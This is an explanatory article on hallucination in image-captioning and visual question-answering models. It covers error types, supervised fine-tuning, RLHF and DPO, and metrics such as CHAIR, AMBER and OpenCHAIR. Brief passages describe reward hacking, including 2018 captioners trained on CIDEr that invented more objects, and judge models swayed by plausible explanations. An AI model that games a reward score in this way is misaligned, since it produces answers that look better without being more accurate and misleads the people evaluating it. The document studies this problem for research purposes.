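# Hallucination in image captioning and visual question answering: how it is measured and whether preference training reduces it

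## What hallucination about images is, and how preference training works

A vision-language model takes an image and some text and writes text in reply. People use such models to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about medical scans. The replies are nearly always well formed, but some contain statements that the image does not support, which researchers call hallucinations.

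A test set of 24 images in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) includes a photograph of an open refrigerator. The paper, by Liu, Li and colleagues, introduced LLaVA, an early open vision-language model. In the photograph, a small bag of baby carrots lies on a box of strawberries on the left, a carton of milk stands in the middle, and three yogurts sit on a box of blueberries on the right. Suppose two models describe the picture. The first writes, "The fridge holds strawberries, baby carrots, a carton of milk, blueberries and three yogurts." The second writes, "This well-stocked fridge offers everything for a healthy breakfast, with fresh strawberries, milk, a bottle of orange juice and several pots of strawberry yogurt." The second answer reads better, but the orange juice and the strawberry yogurt have no basis in the photograph.

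Those two answers are illustrations, but the yogurt error is real. Liu and colleagues asked LLaVA whether the fridge contained strawberry-flavored yogurt, and it answered yes. The fridge contained strawberries and yogurt separately, and the model combined them.

In captioning, a model describes an image freely. In visual question answering, it answers a specific question about the image, and the answer may be one word, a choice among options or a paragraph. A captioning model can leave out whatever is hard to make out, but a model asked about a particular item, such as yogurt, has to give an answer or decline.

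### Kinds of error

Object hallucination is naming an object that is not in the image, such as a bottle of orange juice. A model can also make mistakes about objects that are in the image. It can get an attribute wrong (a white milk carton described as green), a count (four yogurts), a position (strawberries on the right) or a relation between two objects (blueberries on top of the yogurts).

In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), human annotators corrected about 1,400 answers from a model named Muffin, which gives a sense of how common each kind of hallucination is. The corrected answers averaged 64.4 words, with 2.65 corrected passages each. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3%, numbers for 16.5%, attributes for 10.0% and actions for 5.3%, with the rest miscellaneous. These figures cover only one 2023 model on one set of prompts, but a metric that counts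 only invented objects would have missed more than half of what these annotators found.

*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses a different scheme, with three levels. The object level covers errors in type (apples described as peaches), number and location, so a miscount is an object error. The attribute level covers color, shape and posture, and the scene level covers relations and events. Anyone comparing "object" error rates across papers has to check which scheme each paper uses.

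Human answers are also an imperfect guide to what an image shows. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had people answer two-option versions of questions from ten existing benchmarks. Accuracy was 66.9% when participants saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. On V\*, where the answer often depends on a small detail in a large image, even the second group reached only 60.6%, compared with a published human score of 98.95%. The formats differ, so the comparison is rough, but for fine detail people's answers depend a good deal on the screen and the time allowed.

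### Wrong about the image, wrong about the world

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, distinguish faithfulness from factuality. Faithfulness is consistency with the model's source, which here is the image, while factuality is consistency with knowledge about the world. For example, a caption that correctly identifies the Louvre and dates its glass pyramid to the nineteenth century is faithful to the image but factually wrong.

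General knowledge can conflict with what an image shows. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) uses a picture of a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder. If a model says the bird is a parrot, its answer is plausible for pirates in general but wrong for this image.

Ji and colleagues also distinguish intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the source, from extrinsic hallucination, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. The fridge example is a borderline case. The flavor of one small yogurt cup is given as unknown in the detailed human description of the photograph, so LLaVA's "yes" was arguably a guess. It still counts as a hallucination here because nothing in the image supports it.

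The boundary between faithfulness and factuality is blurry in practice. One model mistook the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids, and another read an X-ray of lungs affected by COVID-19 as healthy. Chen and colleagues classify both as factuality errors, but both also misdescribe the image, and spotting the error just takes some prior knowledge.

*Once Correct, Still Wrong* (Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to separate missing knowledge from failure to use the image. It paired each image with one true statement and two false but culturally plausible ones. For a photograph of a traditional khanjar dagger, the false statements were that it was a ceremonial sword and that it was a hunting knife. An error counted as a hallucination only if the model accepted the true statement and also accepted a false one. Gemma-3-27B, tested in Modern Standard Arabic, accepted 93% of the true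 statements, and in 30% of those cases it also accepted at least one false alternative. Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for these errors.

### How the image reaches the language model

A language model works on vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). To let it use a picture, a designer has to turn the picture into vectors of the same kind. LLaVA does this in two steps. A vision encoder named CLIP, which earlier training on images and their captions has already shaped, converts the image into a grid of feature vectors $Z$. A matrix $W$ then maps them into the space of word vectors:

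$$H = W Z$$

The language model processes the columns of $H$ alongside the words of the prompt, as if they were extra words. Other designs compress the image features first or feed them into the language model through separate attention layers. At least one (Fuyu-8B) has no vision encoder and projects raw image patches directly into the language model.

From there on the model writes one token at a time. With $I$ for the image, $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_L)$ for an answer of $L$ tokens, the probability of the whole answer is

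$$\pi_\theta(y \mid I, x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} \pi_\theta(y_i \mid I, x, y_{<i})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $\theta$ its adjustable weights and $y_{<i}$ the tokens already written. The image appears in every factor, but so do the prompt and all the earlier words, and nothing in the formula fixes how much each contributes. After "on the pirate's shoulder sits a", English text alone makes "parrot" likely.

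Sometimes the question contains a false premise. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with an image of a parked motorcycle with nobody on it and a question asking the rider's gender. LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and a version with additional fine-tuning answered that it was a man.

Vankadaru and DuTell measured how often eleven open models favor the expected answer over the one the image shows, using images that clash with expectation. They kept only the cases in which a model favored the expected answer when it had no image. With the image present, the models favored the image's answer in 64% to 82% of these cases, depending on the model. Blurring the image and strengthening the expectation both shifted the models toward the expected answer, but together these two factors explained only 3% to 10%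 of the variation between cases.

### Supervised fine-tuning

LLaVA learned to answer questions by imitation. In a first stage Liu and colleagues trained only the matrix $W$, on 595,000 images with captions. In the second they trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 example answers, and left the vision encoder unchanged throughout. Training a model to reproduce example answers is supervised fine-tuning, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability above:

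$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid I, x, y_{<i})$$

The loss falls as each token of the example answer becomes more probable, whether or not the token is true of the image, so the quality of the examples matters. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's example answers from human captions and lists of objects with their coordinates. Where GPT-4 embellished, the loss pushed LLaVA to embellish too. Yu and colleagues describe training on such mismatched text as "essentially teaching them to hallucinate". They add that randomly cropping training images can also create a mismatch by cutting out an object that the example answer mentions.

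They also attribute hallucination to a gap in supervised fine-tuning, which gives the model answers to copy but none to avoid. Preference training adds examples of answers to avoid.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same image and prompt, with the better one labeled the winner, $y_w$, and the other the loser, $y_l$. In the fridge example, the plain list would be $y_w$ and the breakfast answer $y_l$, if the person choosing checks the yogurt.

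The older way of using such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its first step is to fit a reward model $r_\phi$, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with its output layer changed so that it gives a single number. The fitting rests on an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person picks one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. The loss, with the image written in as Sun and colleagues do, is

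$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(I, x, y_w) - r_\phi(I, x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all pairs, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ for the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the reward model scores both answers equally, $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ and the loss is 0.693. The loss falls to 0.127 if the right answer scores 2 points higher, and rises to 2.127 if the wrong one does. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, a single score has no meaning by itself.

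In the next step the vision-language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the expected score minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(I, x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid I, x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I, x)\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this step. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers the model now writes, so it grows as the two models drift apart. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily this drift is penalized. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that is twenty times as probable as it was under the reference model loses $0.1 \times \log 20$, or about 0.3 points of reward.

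The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on only a limited range of answers, and its scores become less reliable outside that range. A model trained hard enough to maximize those scores can learn to produce answers that score well without being better, a problem called reward hacking.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their derivation starts from the objective above, whose best possible solution $\pi^*$ has a known form. It takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by a constant $Z$ so that everything sums to one. Solving for the reward gives

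$$r(I, x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid I, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I, x)} + \beta \log Z(I, x)$$

$Z$ would be hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. Putting the trained model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and substituting into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

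$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I, x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid I, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid I, x)}\right)\right]$$

Each logarithm measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began. The loss falls when the winner gains on the loser.

A hypothetical example using the fridge pair, with $\beta = 0.1$, shows how this behaves. Whole answers have tiny probabilities, so the example uses their natural logarithms. Suppose the reference model gives the accurate answer a log probability of $-42$ and the partly invented breakfast answer $-40$. The breakfast answer is then about seven times as likely.

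| | Log-probability, accurate answer | Log-probability, invented answer | Value inside $\sigma$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −42 | −40 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | −40 | −45 | 0.7 | 0.403 |
| Outcome B | −44 | −53 | 1.1 | 0.287 |

In outcome A, the log-probability of the accurate answer has risen by 2 and that of the invented one has fallen by 5. The value inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-5) = 0.7$, and since $\sigma(0.7) = 0.668$, the loss is 0.403. The pair also has less effect on the weights as training shifts probability toward the accurate answer. The factor that scales the update, $\sigma(-0.7)$, is 0.33, down from 0.5 at the start.

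Outcome B has the lower loss even though training made the accurate answer about seven times less probable, because the probability of the invented answer fell by a larger factor. The probability that both answers lost goes to other answers, and the loss does not measure whether those are any good. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists many methods that use the standard loss unchanged and one, mDPO, that adds a term to stop the preferred answer from losing probability.

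The loss also doesn't capture why one answer was preferred. *RLHF-V*, by Yu and colleagues, divides the difference between two answers into three parts: the behavior people want, shallow features that happen to go along with it, and random variation in wording. The accurate answer about the fridge doesn't mention orange juice, but it is also shorter and leaves out the remark about breakfast. Training on many pairs like this one could teach a model to check for juice or to write short lists.

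### Two recurring problems of measurement

Researchers usually count errors in ways that favor short lists. The response-level rate is the share of answers with at least one hallucination, and the mention-level rate is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image. A caption that names ten objects, two of them invented, has a mention-level rate of 20%. A caption that names only the three most obvious objects has a rate of 0%, even if the model that wrote it is no better at recognizing objects. Researchers therefore also need to measure coverage, the share of what is in the image that the answer mentions.

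Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, tested how much this matters for four public models that had started as LLaVA-1.5-7B and gone through preference training. On 500 photographs, the mention-level rate fell from 14.4% to between 3.4% and 12.1%. Coverage of the labeled objects fell as well, from 80.5% to between 65.1% and 76.2%. Lee then took the original model and, with no training at all, raised the score of the marker that ends an answer, so that it stopped sooner. Once its coverage had dropped to match that of each trained model, early stopping alone had reproduced 61%, 77% and 86% of the improvement for three of the four. (The fourth had improved too little for a stable figure.)

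At least for some models, part of the reduction remains at equal coverage. The best of them, RLAIF-V, still had a mention-level hallucination rate 4.3 points below the original model's. The rest of its reduction came from naming fewer kinds of object. Word counts would not have revealed this, because RLAIF-V's captions were slightly longer than the original's, at 93 words against 90.

Other methods show the same trade-off. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports that rewarding captions with one overall score quickly suppressed hallucinations but made the captions omit many more facts. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026), an intervention inside the model reduced hallucinations but also shortened the average caption from 61.1 to 29.6 words. A similar trade-off appears in yes-or-no tests, where Mousi and colleagues found that Fanar, an Arabic-focused model, had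 a low hallucination rate partly because it rejected true statements along with false ones.

Graders can push in the opposite direction, toward more detailed answers. Sun and colleagues show a photograph with the slogan "Welcome to Houston, Texas". One model answers that it was taken at the Houston airport. Another, trained with RLHF, answers that it was taken in the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport and cites the sign as evidence that this is the airport. The reference answer is only that it was taken at an airport in Houston, which has two large ones. Sun and colleagues present the longer answer as more helpful, but they warn elsewhere in the paper that verbose answers may please users and automated graders while adding hallucinations.

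Judge models, which grade other models' answers, are open to this. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 judges an image, a question and a candidate answer, and varied only whether an explanation came with the answer. Without one, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average, fewer than the half that random guessing would reject. With an ordinary, plausible explanation, they rejected only 29.7%. They also rejected fewer correct answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, and the effect would be easy to miss if only accuracy were measured. Two of the 14, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when an explanation was included.

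Improving a judge model's perception of images would only partly improve its judgments. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, paired correct answers with copies containing a false visual detail. Two judge models failed to rank the correct answer higher in 30.5% and 23.5% of cases. In more than half of those failures, the judge had correctly answered a direct question about the image but did not apply that answer when ranking.

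People have a related weakness, at least with text. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), a text-only study, compared crowdworkers with more careful expert annotators. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in answers written in an unassertive tone than in ordinary answers, while the experts found fewer.

This affects training as well as testing, because crowdworkers and judge models also label preference pairs. If the labeler picks the breakfast answer, it becomes $y_w$, and the DPO loss will raise the probability of mentioning the orange juice.

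## The CHAIR study of 2018: counting invented objects in captions

In 2018, researchers usually graded a captioning model by comparing its captions with ones that people had written for the same images. The main metrics, CIDEr, METEOR and SPICE, make this comparison in different ways, but a caption scores higher on all of them when it shares more content with the human captions. A caption that shares enough content can score well even if it also mentions something that isn't in the picture.

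Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, give the example of a photograph of a woman on the phone. The model Neural Baby Talk captioned it "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench," but there is no bench. Another model, TopDown, wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone." The caption with the bench scored higher than the correct one on CIDEr (0.87 to 0.54) and SPICE (0.22 to 0.13). The correct caption scored slightly higher only on METEOR (0.26 to 0.23).

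Rohrbach and colleagues proposed checking the objects directly, with a metric called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). Researchers still report it eight years later.

### How the count works

CHAIR uses COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. People have written several captions for each photograph, and have outlined and labeled the objects in it that belong to any of 80 types, such as person, dog, bench and dining table. CHAIR ignores objects outside these types.

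A program splits the model's caption into words and makes plurals singular. It then looks up each word in a list of synonyms, which maps "player" to "person", for example. It handles two-word names separately so that a hot dog does not count as a dog. The result is a list of the COCO objects that the caption mentions.

The program compares this with a list of what is in the image, which it compiles from the labels on the outlined objects and from the human captions, put through the same steps. Rohrbach and colleagues found that they needed both sources, because with either one alone the program marked more objects as hallucinated, and many of those marks were wrong. COCO's labelers outlined dining tables but not coffee tables or side tables. People writing captions call all of these "table", though they often leave other objects out.

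Any object on the first list but not the second counts as hallucinated. Two rates follow:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

$\text{CHAIR}_i$ is a mention-level rate and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ a response-level rate. The bench caption mentions three COCO objects: a person, a cell phone and a bench. One of the three is invented, so $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/3, or 0.33. The caption contains a hallucination, so $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1.00. TopDown's caption scores zero on both.

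### Training on the CIDEr score

The captioning models of 2018 were small by later standards. A recurrent network wrote one short sentence from features that an image classifier had extracted. Researchers first trained these models to reproduce human captions, with the same kind of loss as supervised fine-tuning. Many then added a second stage, self-critical training, in which the model samples captions, CIDEr scores them against the human captions, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable. CIDEr plays the role of the reward model in RLHF, so this training was an early test of whether raising a score for caption quality also makes captions more accurate.

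Rohrbach and colleagues compared five models before and after this second stage, on a standard COCO test set of about 5,000 images.

| Model | CIDEr before | CIDEr after | Captions with an invented object, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
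| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

CIDEr rose for all five models, as expected when training optimizes for it, but three of them also invented objects more often. TopDown had the largest gain in CIDEr and the largest increase in invented objects. It ended up inventing them about as often as FC, a much cruder model that receives only a single summary of the image. FC improved slightly, and LRCN did not change. Rohrbach and colleagues suspect that CIDEr penalizes invented objects too lightly, which would make this a case of reward hacking.

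Some of the effect of CIDEr training may depend on how the models generate captions. These figures come from beam search, which keeps several partial captions (five here) as candidates and outputs the most probable. For models without CIDEr training, hallucination rates were lower with five candidates than with fewer. For Att2In after CIDEr training, the rate was higher with five candidates (12.2%) than with one (10.8%). So with a single candidate, CIDEr training may not have made Att2In any worse. The gap for TopDown is several times larger and harder to attribute to beam search.

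A different training target had the opposite effect. One model in the study was trained to write captions that a second network could not tell from human ones. This lowered its CIDEr score from 100.4 to 79.3, but it also lowered the share of its captions with an invented object from 10.7% to 8.2%.

*Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) repeated the CIDEr comparison on larger models pretrained on millions of images with text. On COCO, CIDEr training now did little harm. The rate for VinVL Base rose from 10.0% to 10.9%, and for OFA Large it fell from 8.9% to 8.1%. The paper also tested the models on NoCaps, a set of photographs with many kinds of object that COCO's captions do not cover. There the rate for VinVL Base rose from 21.2% to 32.1%, even though its CIDEr score improved. The rate for OFA Large rose too, from 10.2% to 12.4%, so a test on COCO alone would have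 missed most of the harm. In one example, VinVL Base correctly described a green waste container "with a face painted on it", but after CIDEr training it described a picture of a dog on the container.

In *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to reward a model for not contradicting the human captions. With this reward alone, the model's captions became less descriptive, so the researchers had to add a second reward for including enough detail.

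### Errors from the image and errors from the words

Rohrbach and colleagues also asked where invented objects come from. A model might misread the image, or it might add a word that often follows the words it has already written. One of their example captions reads "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but the image contains no fork.

They trained two models to tell these cases apart. The first predicts objects from the image alone, using the same visual features as the captioning models. If it gives the invented word a high probability $P(w \mid I)$, the error has high image consistency, which suggests a misreading of the image. The second predicts the next word from the preceding words alone. If the invented word ranks $R$th among its predictions, the error's language consistency is $1/R$. For the plate of food, the language model ranked "fork" first for the last word, followed by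 "spoon" and "bowl". The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, but no fork.

The study then compared TopDown with four stripped-down versions of it. The full model invented an object in 10.8% of captions in this experiment. Replacing its attention mechanism, which lets it weigh different parts of the image at each word, with a simple average raised that to 14.2%. Removing all information about where things are in the image raised it to 25.7%. The versions that hallucinated less tended to make errors consistent with the image model, while those that hallucinated more made errors consistent with the language model. With only five related models, this pattern is suggestive at best, but something similar appeared in a single training run of FC, whose errors resembled the language model's early on and the image model's later.

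The invented objects fit the same account. Between 20% and 50% of them were furniture, depending on the model. The most common for nearly every model was a dining table, often mentioned after the words "sitting" or "top". Captions for images of cats tended to include invented laptops. TopDown's hallucination rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3% when it was tested on combinations of objects that had not occurred together in the training captions.

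An invented object can also change the words after it. Rohrbach and colleagues made a version of TopDown that could not name COCO objects absent from the image, and compared its captions with the original model's. In 47.3% of cases the words following the hallucination were different, and sometimes one hallucinated object led to another, such as a cat and then a chair.

### Agreement with human ratings

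The standard scores correlated only weakly with the absence of invented objects in a caption. Across individual captions from three models, the correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.32, with SPICE the highest for each model.

Rohrbach and colleagues tested whether CHAIR captured something people care about, using 500 images with captions from five models. Three crowdworkers rated each caption from 1 to 5 by preference. For each image, the researchers correlated the ratings with each standard score, and then with that score plus $1 - \text{CHAIR}_s$ for the caption.

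| Score | Correlation with human ratings | With CHAIR added |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.269 | 0.299 |
| CIDEr | 0.282 | 0.321 |
| SPICE | 0.248 | 0.277 |

Adding CHAIR improved agreement with human judgments every time, but only slightly, and even the best combination agrees only loosely with them. The workers also said only which captions they liked, without being asked to look for invented objects. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people dislike captions with invented objects, but it does not test whether CHAIR marks the right words.

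### Why length matters

Captions in the 2018 study averaged about nine words, and Rohrbach and colleagues found no clear link between a model's average caption length and its hallucination rate. Later vision-language models write whole paragraphs, and their hallucination rate depends strongly on length.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being wrong about each object it names, and that its errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in an answer that names $n$ objects is

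$$1 - 0.95^{\,n}$$

If the mention-level rate is 5% and errors are independent, a caption that names 3 objects has a 14% chance of including at least one invented object, and a caption that names 12 has a 46% chance. A model that learned to name 3 objects instead of 12 would therefore cut its response-level rate by more than two thirds without getting better at recognizing objects.

One invented object can lead to another, so real errors are not independent. They cluster in fewer answers, which makes the response-level rate lower than the formula predicts. Errors also become more common further into an answer. In *AMBER*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested four of the more accurate models of that year and found invented objects mostly in the middle and later parts of their descriptions. Shortening an answer therefore tends to lower the mention-level rate as well.

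Some researchers control for answer length by setting a maximum. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) reports CHAIR twice, once with answers capped at 64 tokens and once at 512. A cap makes the longest answers comparable in length, but a model that stops well short of it still has an advantage.

### Long descriptions: Object HalBench and AMBER

Object HalBench applies the CHAIR idea to long answers. For *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues asked each model for a detailed description using eight different wordings, because results from a single wording were less stable. The test compares the objects in the answers with COCO's labels. The response-level rate is the share of answers with at least one invented object, and the mention-level rate is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image. Neither rate measures how many of the objects in the image an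 answer mentions. LLaVA's rates were 63.0% and 29.5%, while those of GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading vision model at the time, were 13.6% and 7.3%.

CHAIR scores also vary a lot between papers. Yu and colleagues report 46.3% and 22.6% for LLaVA-1.5, the successor to LLaVA. In *YARD*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report 27.0% and 10.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Model size, answer length and how a program extracts the objects could each account for some of the difference. A new method's score therefore means little unless the same researchers also tested the model the method started from.

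AMBER adds the missing coverage measure. Wang and colleagues collected 1,004 images, avoiding ones with public labels that models might have trained on. Annotators listed every visible object in each image, including background such as floors and carpets. The lists cover 337 types of object, compared with COCO's 80. The annotators also listed absent objects that a model would be likely to hallucinate. The prompt for the captioning part of the test is "Describe this image."

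Write $R$ for the set of objects an answer mentions (counting only words that appear somewhere in AMBER's annotations), $A$ for the objects in the image and $H$ for the likely inventions. The measures for one answer are

$$\text{CHAIR} = 1 - \frac{|R \cap A|}{|R|} \qquad \text{Cover} = \frac{|R \cap A|}{|A|} \qquad \text{Cog} = \frac{|R \cap H|}{|R|}$$

A fourth measure, Hal, is 1 if the answer has any invented object and 0 otherwise. Suppose the annotators had listed ten objects in the photograph of the open fridge, and orange juice as a likely invention. The answer about a healthy breakfast mentions a fridge, strawberries, milk, orange juice and yogurt. Only the orange juice is invented, so CHAIR is 20%, Cover is 40%, Hal is 1 and Cog is 20%. The plain list names six real objects and no invented ones, so its CHAIR is 0% and its Cover is 60%.

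Papers use the name CHAIR for two different quantities. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the 2018 measure, used on COCO, pools all the mentions, whereas AMBER computes the rate for each answer and then averages the rates. If one answer has 1 invented object out of 2 and another has 1 out of 10, pooling gives 17% and AMBER's method gives 30%.

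Measuring coverage changes how models compare. In Wang and colleagues' results, GPT-4V covered more of the objects than Qwen-VL (67.1% against 49.4%), and a smaller share of its mentions were wrong (4.6% against 5.5%). Qwen-VL looks more accurate only on the response-level rate, the share of answers with an invented object (23.6% against 30.7% for GPT-4V). They also cut answers off at different points and found that both coverage and the response-level rate rose with answer length.

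Newer models show this more strongly. *SAVAA* (2026) includes AMBER scores for three of them, set here beside the 2023 result for LLaVA-1.5.

| Model | Invented share of mentions (CHAIR) | Coverage | Answers with an invented object (Hal) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.8% | 51.0% | 36.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 7.8% | 63.9% | 49.2% | *SAVAA* |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.7% | 73.6% | 59.2% | *SAVAA* |
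| InternVL3.5-8B | 7.5% | 74.2% | 62.2% | *SAVAA* |

The newest models have the worst response-level rate, about the same mention-level rate as the others, and clearly better coverage. Naming more objects explains much of the rise in the response-level rate, though perhaps not all of it. If each named object had an independent 7.7% chance of being wrong, 38% of answers naming 6 objects would contain an error, compared with 51% of answers naming 9. Coverage grew by about the same proportion as this increase from 6 to 9 objects.

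Object HalBench ranks the same models in the opposite order. *YARD*, by Chen and colleagues, reports an invented object in 7.9% of answers from Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with the 27.0% for LLaVA-1.5. AMBER's longer object list may be part of the reason. AMBER counts a correctly mentioned small background object as invented if the annotators left it out, and more detailed descriptions are more likely to mention such objects. Whatever the reason, different models' response-level rates are not comparable across the two tests.

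### Beyond the 80 types: OpenCHAIR

CHAIR's word list can make it miss invented objects or count objects the caption never mentioned. Ben-Kish and colleagues give the example of a child playing the drums, which a model describes as "A man playing the guitar". COCO has no guitar type, so CHAIR ignores the guitar. The synonym list treats "man" and "child" as the same type, so CHAIR counts the man as correct, and the caption gets a perfect score. A caption that calls a goose a duck also passes, because both count as "bird". Wang and colleagues found that word-matching programs may mistake the color "orange" for the fruit, as did Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024) in *ALOHa*.

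Ben-Kish and colleagues built OpenCHAIR to avoid CHAIR's fixed list of objects. A language model, Llama 2, wrote new captions in the style of COCO's but with more varied objects, and an image generator made a picture for each. The researchers checked the pairs by hand and discarded 3%, leaving about 5,000 pairs with 2,400 types of object. To score a captioning model, a program extracts the objects from the model's captions, and a language model judges whether an image with the original caption would contain each one. The hallucination rate is the share of "no" answers.

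They checked both metrics by hand on more than 400 objects each, using captions from four models. Because most mentioned objects are real, they used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on real objects and the accuracy on invented ones. CHAIR scored between 77% and 90%, depending on the captioning model, and OpenCHAIR between 93% and 95%, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the two sets of images were different. OpenCHAIR can also mark a model down for correctly naming what is in a picture, because the picture generator may add things that the original caption doesn't mention. *AdaIAT* (2026) uses a version in which the language model can also answer "uncertain", and leaves those objects out of the rate.

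Petryk and colleagues measured how much the fixed list matters. They mixed unaltered captions with captions in which a wrong object replaced a correct one, so that guessing would be right half the time. CHAIR classified 92.5% of captions correctly when the swaps involved COCO objects, but only 58.3% when they involved the wider range of objects in NoCaps. Their own metric, which uses a language model to find the objects, had an average precision (a related measure) of 69.5% on the wider set but only 61.4% on the COCO swaps. So CHAIR is still a good tool for the objects it covers.

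Their metric also makes allowance for cautious wording. If a caption says a dog is biting "possibly a Frisbee", they don't count an absent Frisbee as a hallucination. CHAIR does, because it only matches words. A model that learned to add "possibly" during preference training would therefore score better on their metric but not on CHAIR.

### CHAIR in 2026

CHAIR is still a standard test. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports it along with AMBER and Object HalBench. But the usual procedure has changed since 2018. For example, *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026), which trains LLaVA-1.5 on preference pairs, uses 500 random COCO images and one prompt asking for a detailed description. $\text{CHAIR}_s$ now applies to a whole paragraph, so scores of 40% or 50% are common, whereas the 2018 models scored 7% to 18%.

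The models in these papers are often old. *Not Blind but Silenced* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports CHAIR scores for Shikra, LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-NeXT, all from 2023 or early 2024. Its main CHAIR table gives the two error rates but no measure of coverage.

Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, report recall alongside CHAIR. With LLaVA-1.5 and a cap of 140 tokens, their method lowered $\text{CHAIR}_s$ from 47.8% to 40.0%, while recall fell from 78.9% to 77.3%. A competing method, SPIN, lowered $\text{CHAIR}_s$ to 43.2%, but its recall fell by more than 5 points and its mention-level rate rose. Their results also show that CHAIR is sensitive to settings. When the unmodified model picked its words partly at random instead of always taking the most probable one, $\text{CHAIR}_s$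 rose from 47.8% to 56.6%, a bigger change than their method made.

In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) examined the trade-off across six methods that change how a model generates text without retraining it. Methods with lower $\text{CHAIR}_s$ tended to have lower recall, with a correlation of 0.73. On AMBER, the correlation between the response-level hallucination rate and coverage was 0.70. Two methods reduced errors on CHAIR without lowering recall, so the trade-off is not inevitable, but no method improved both. They did not test preference training, but Lee found much the same pattern there in a comparison at equal coverage.

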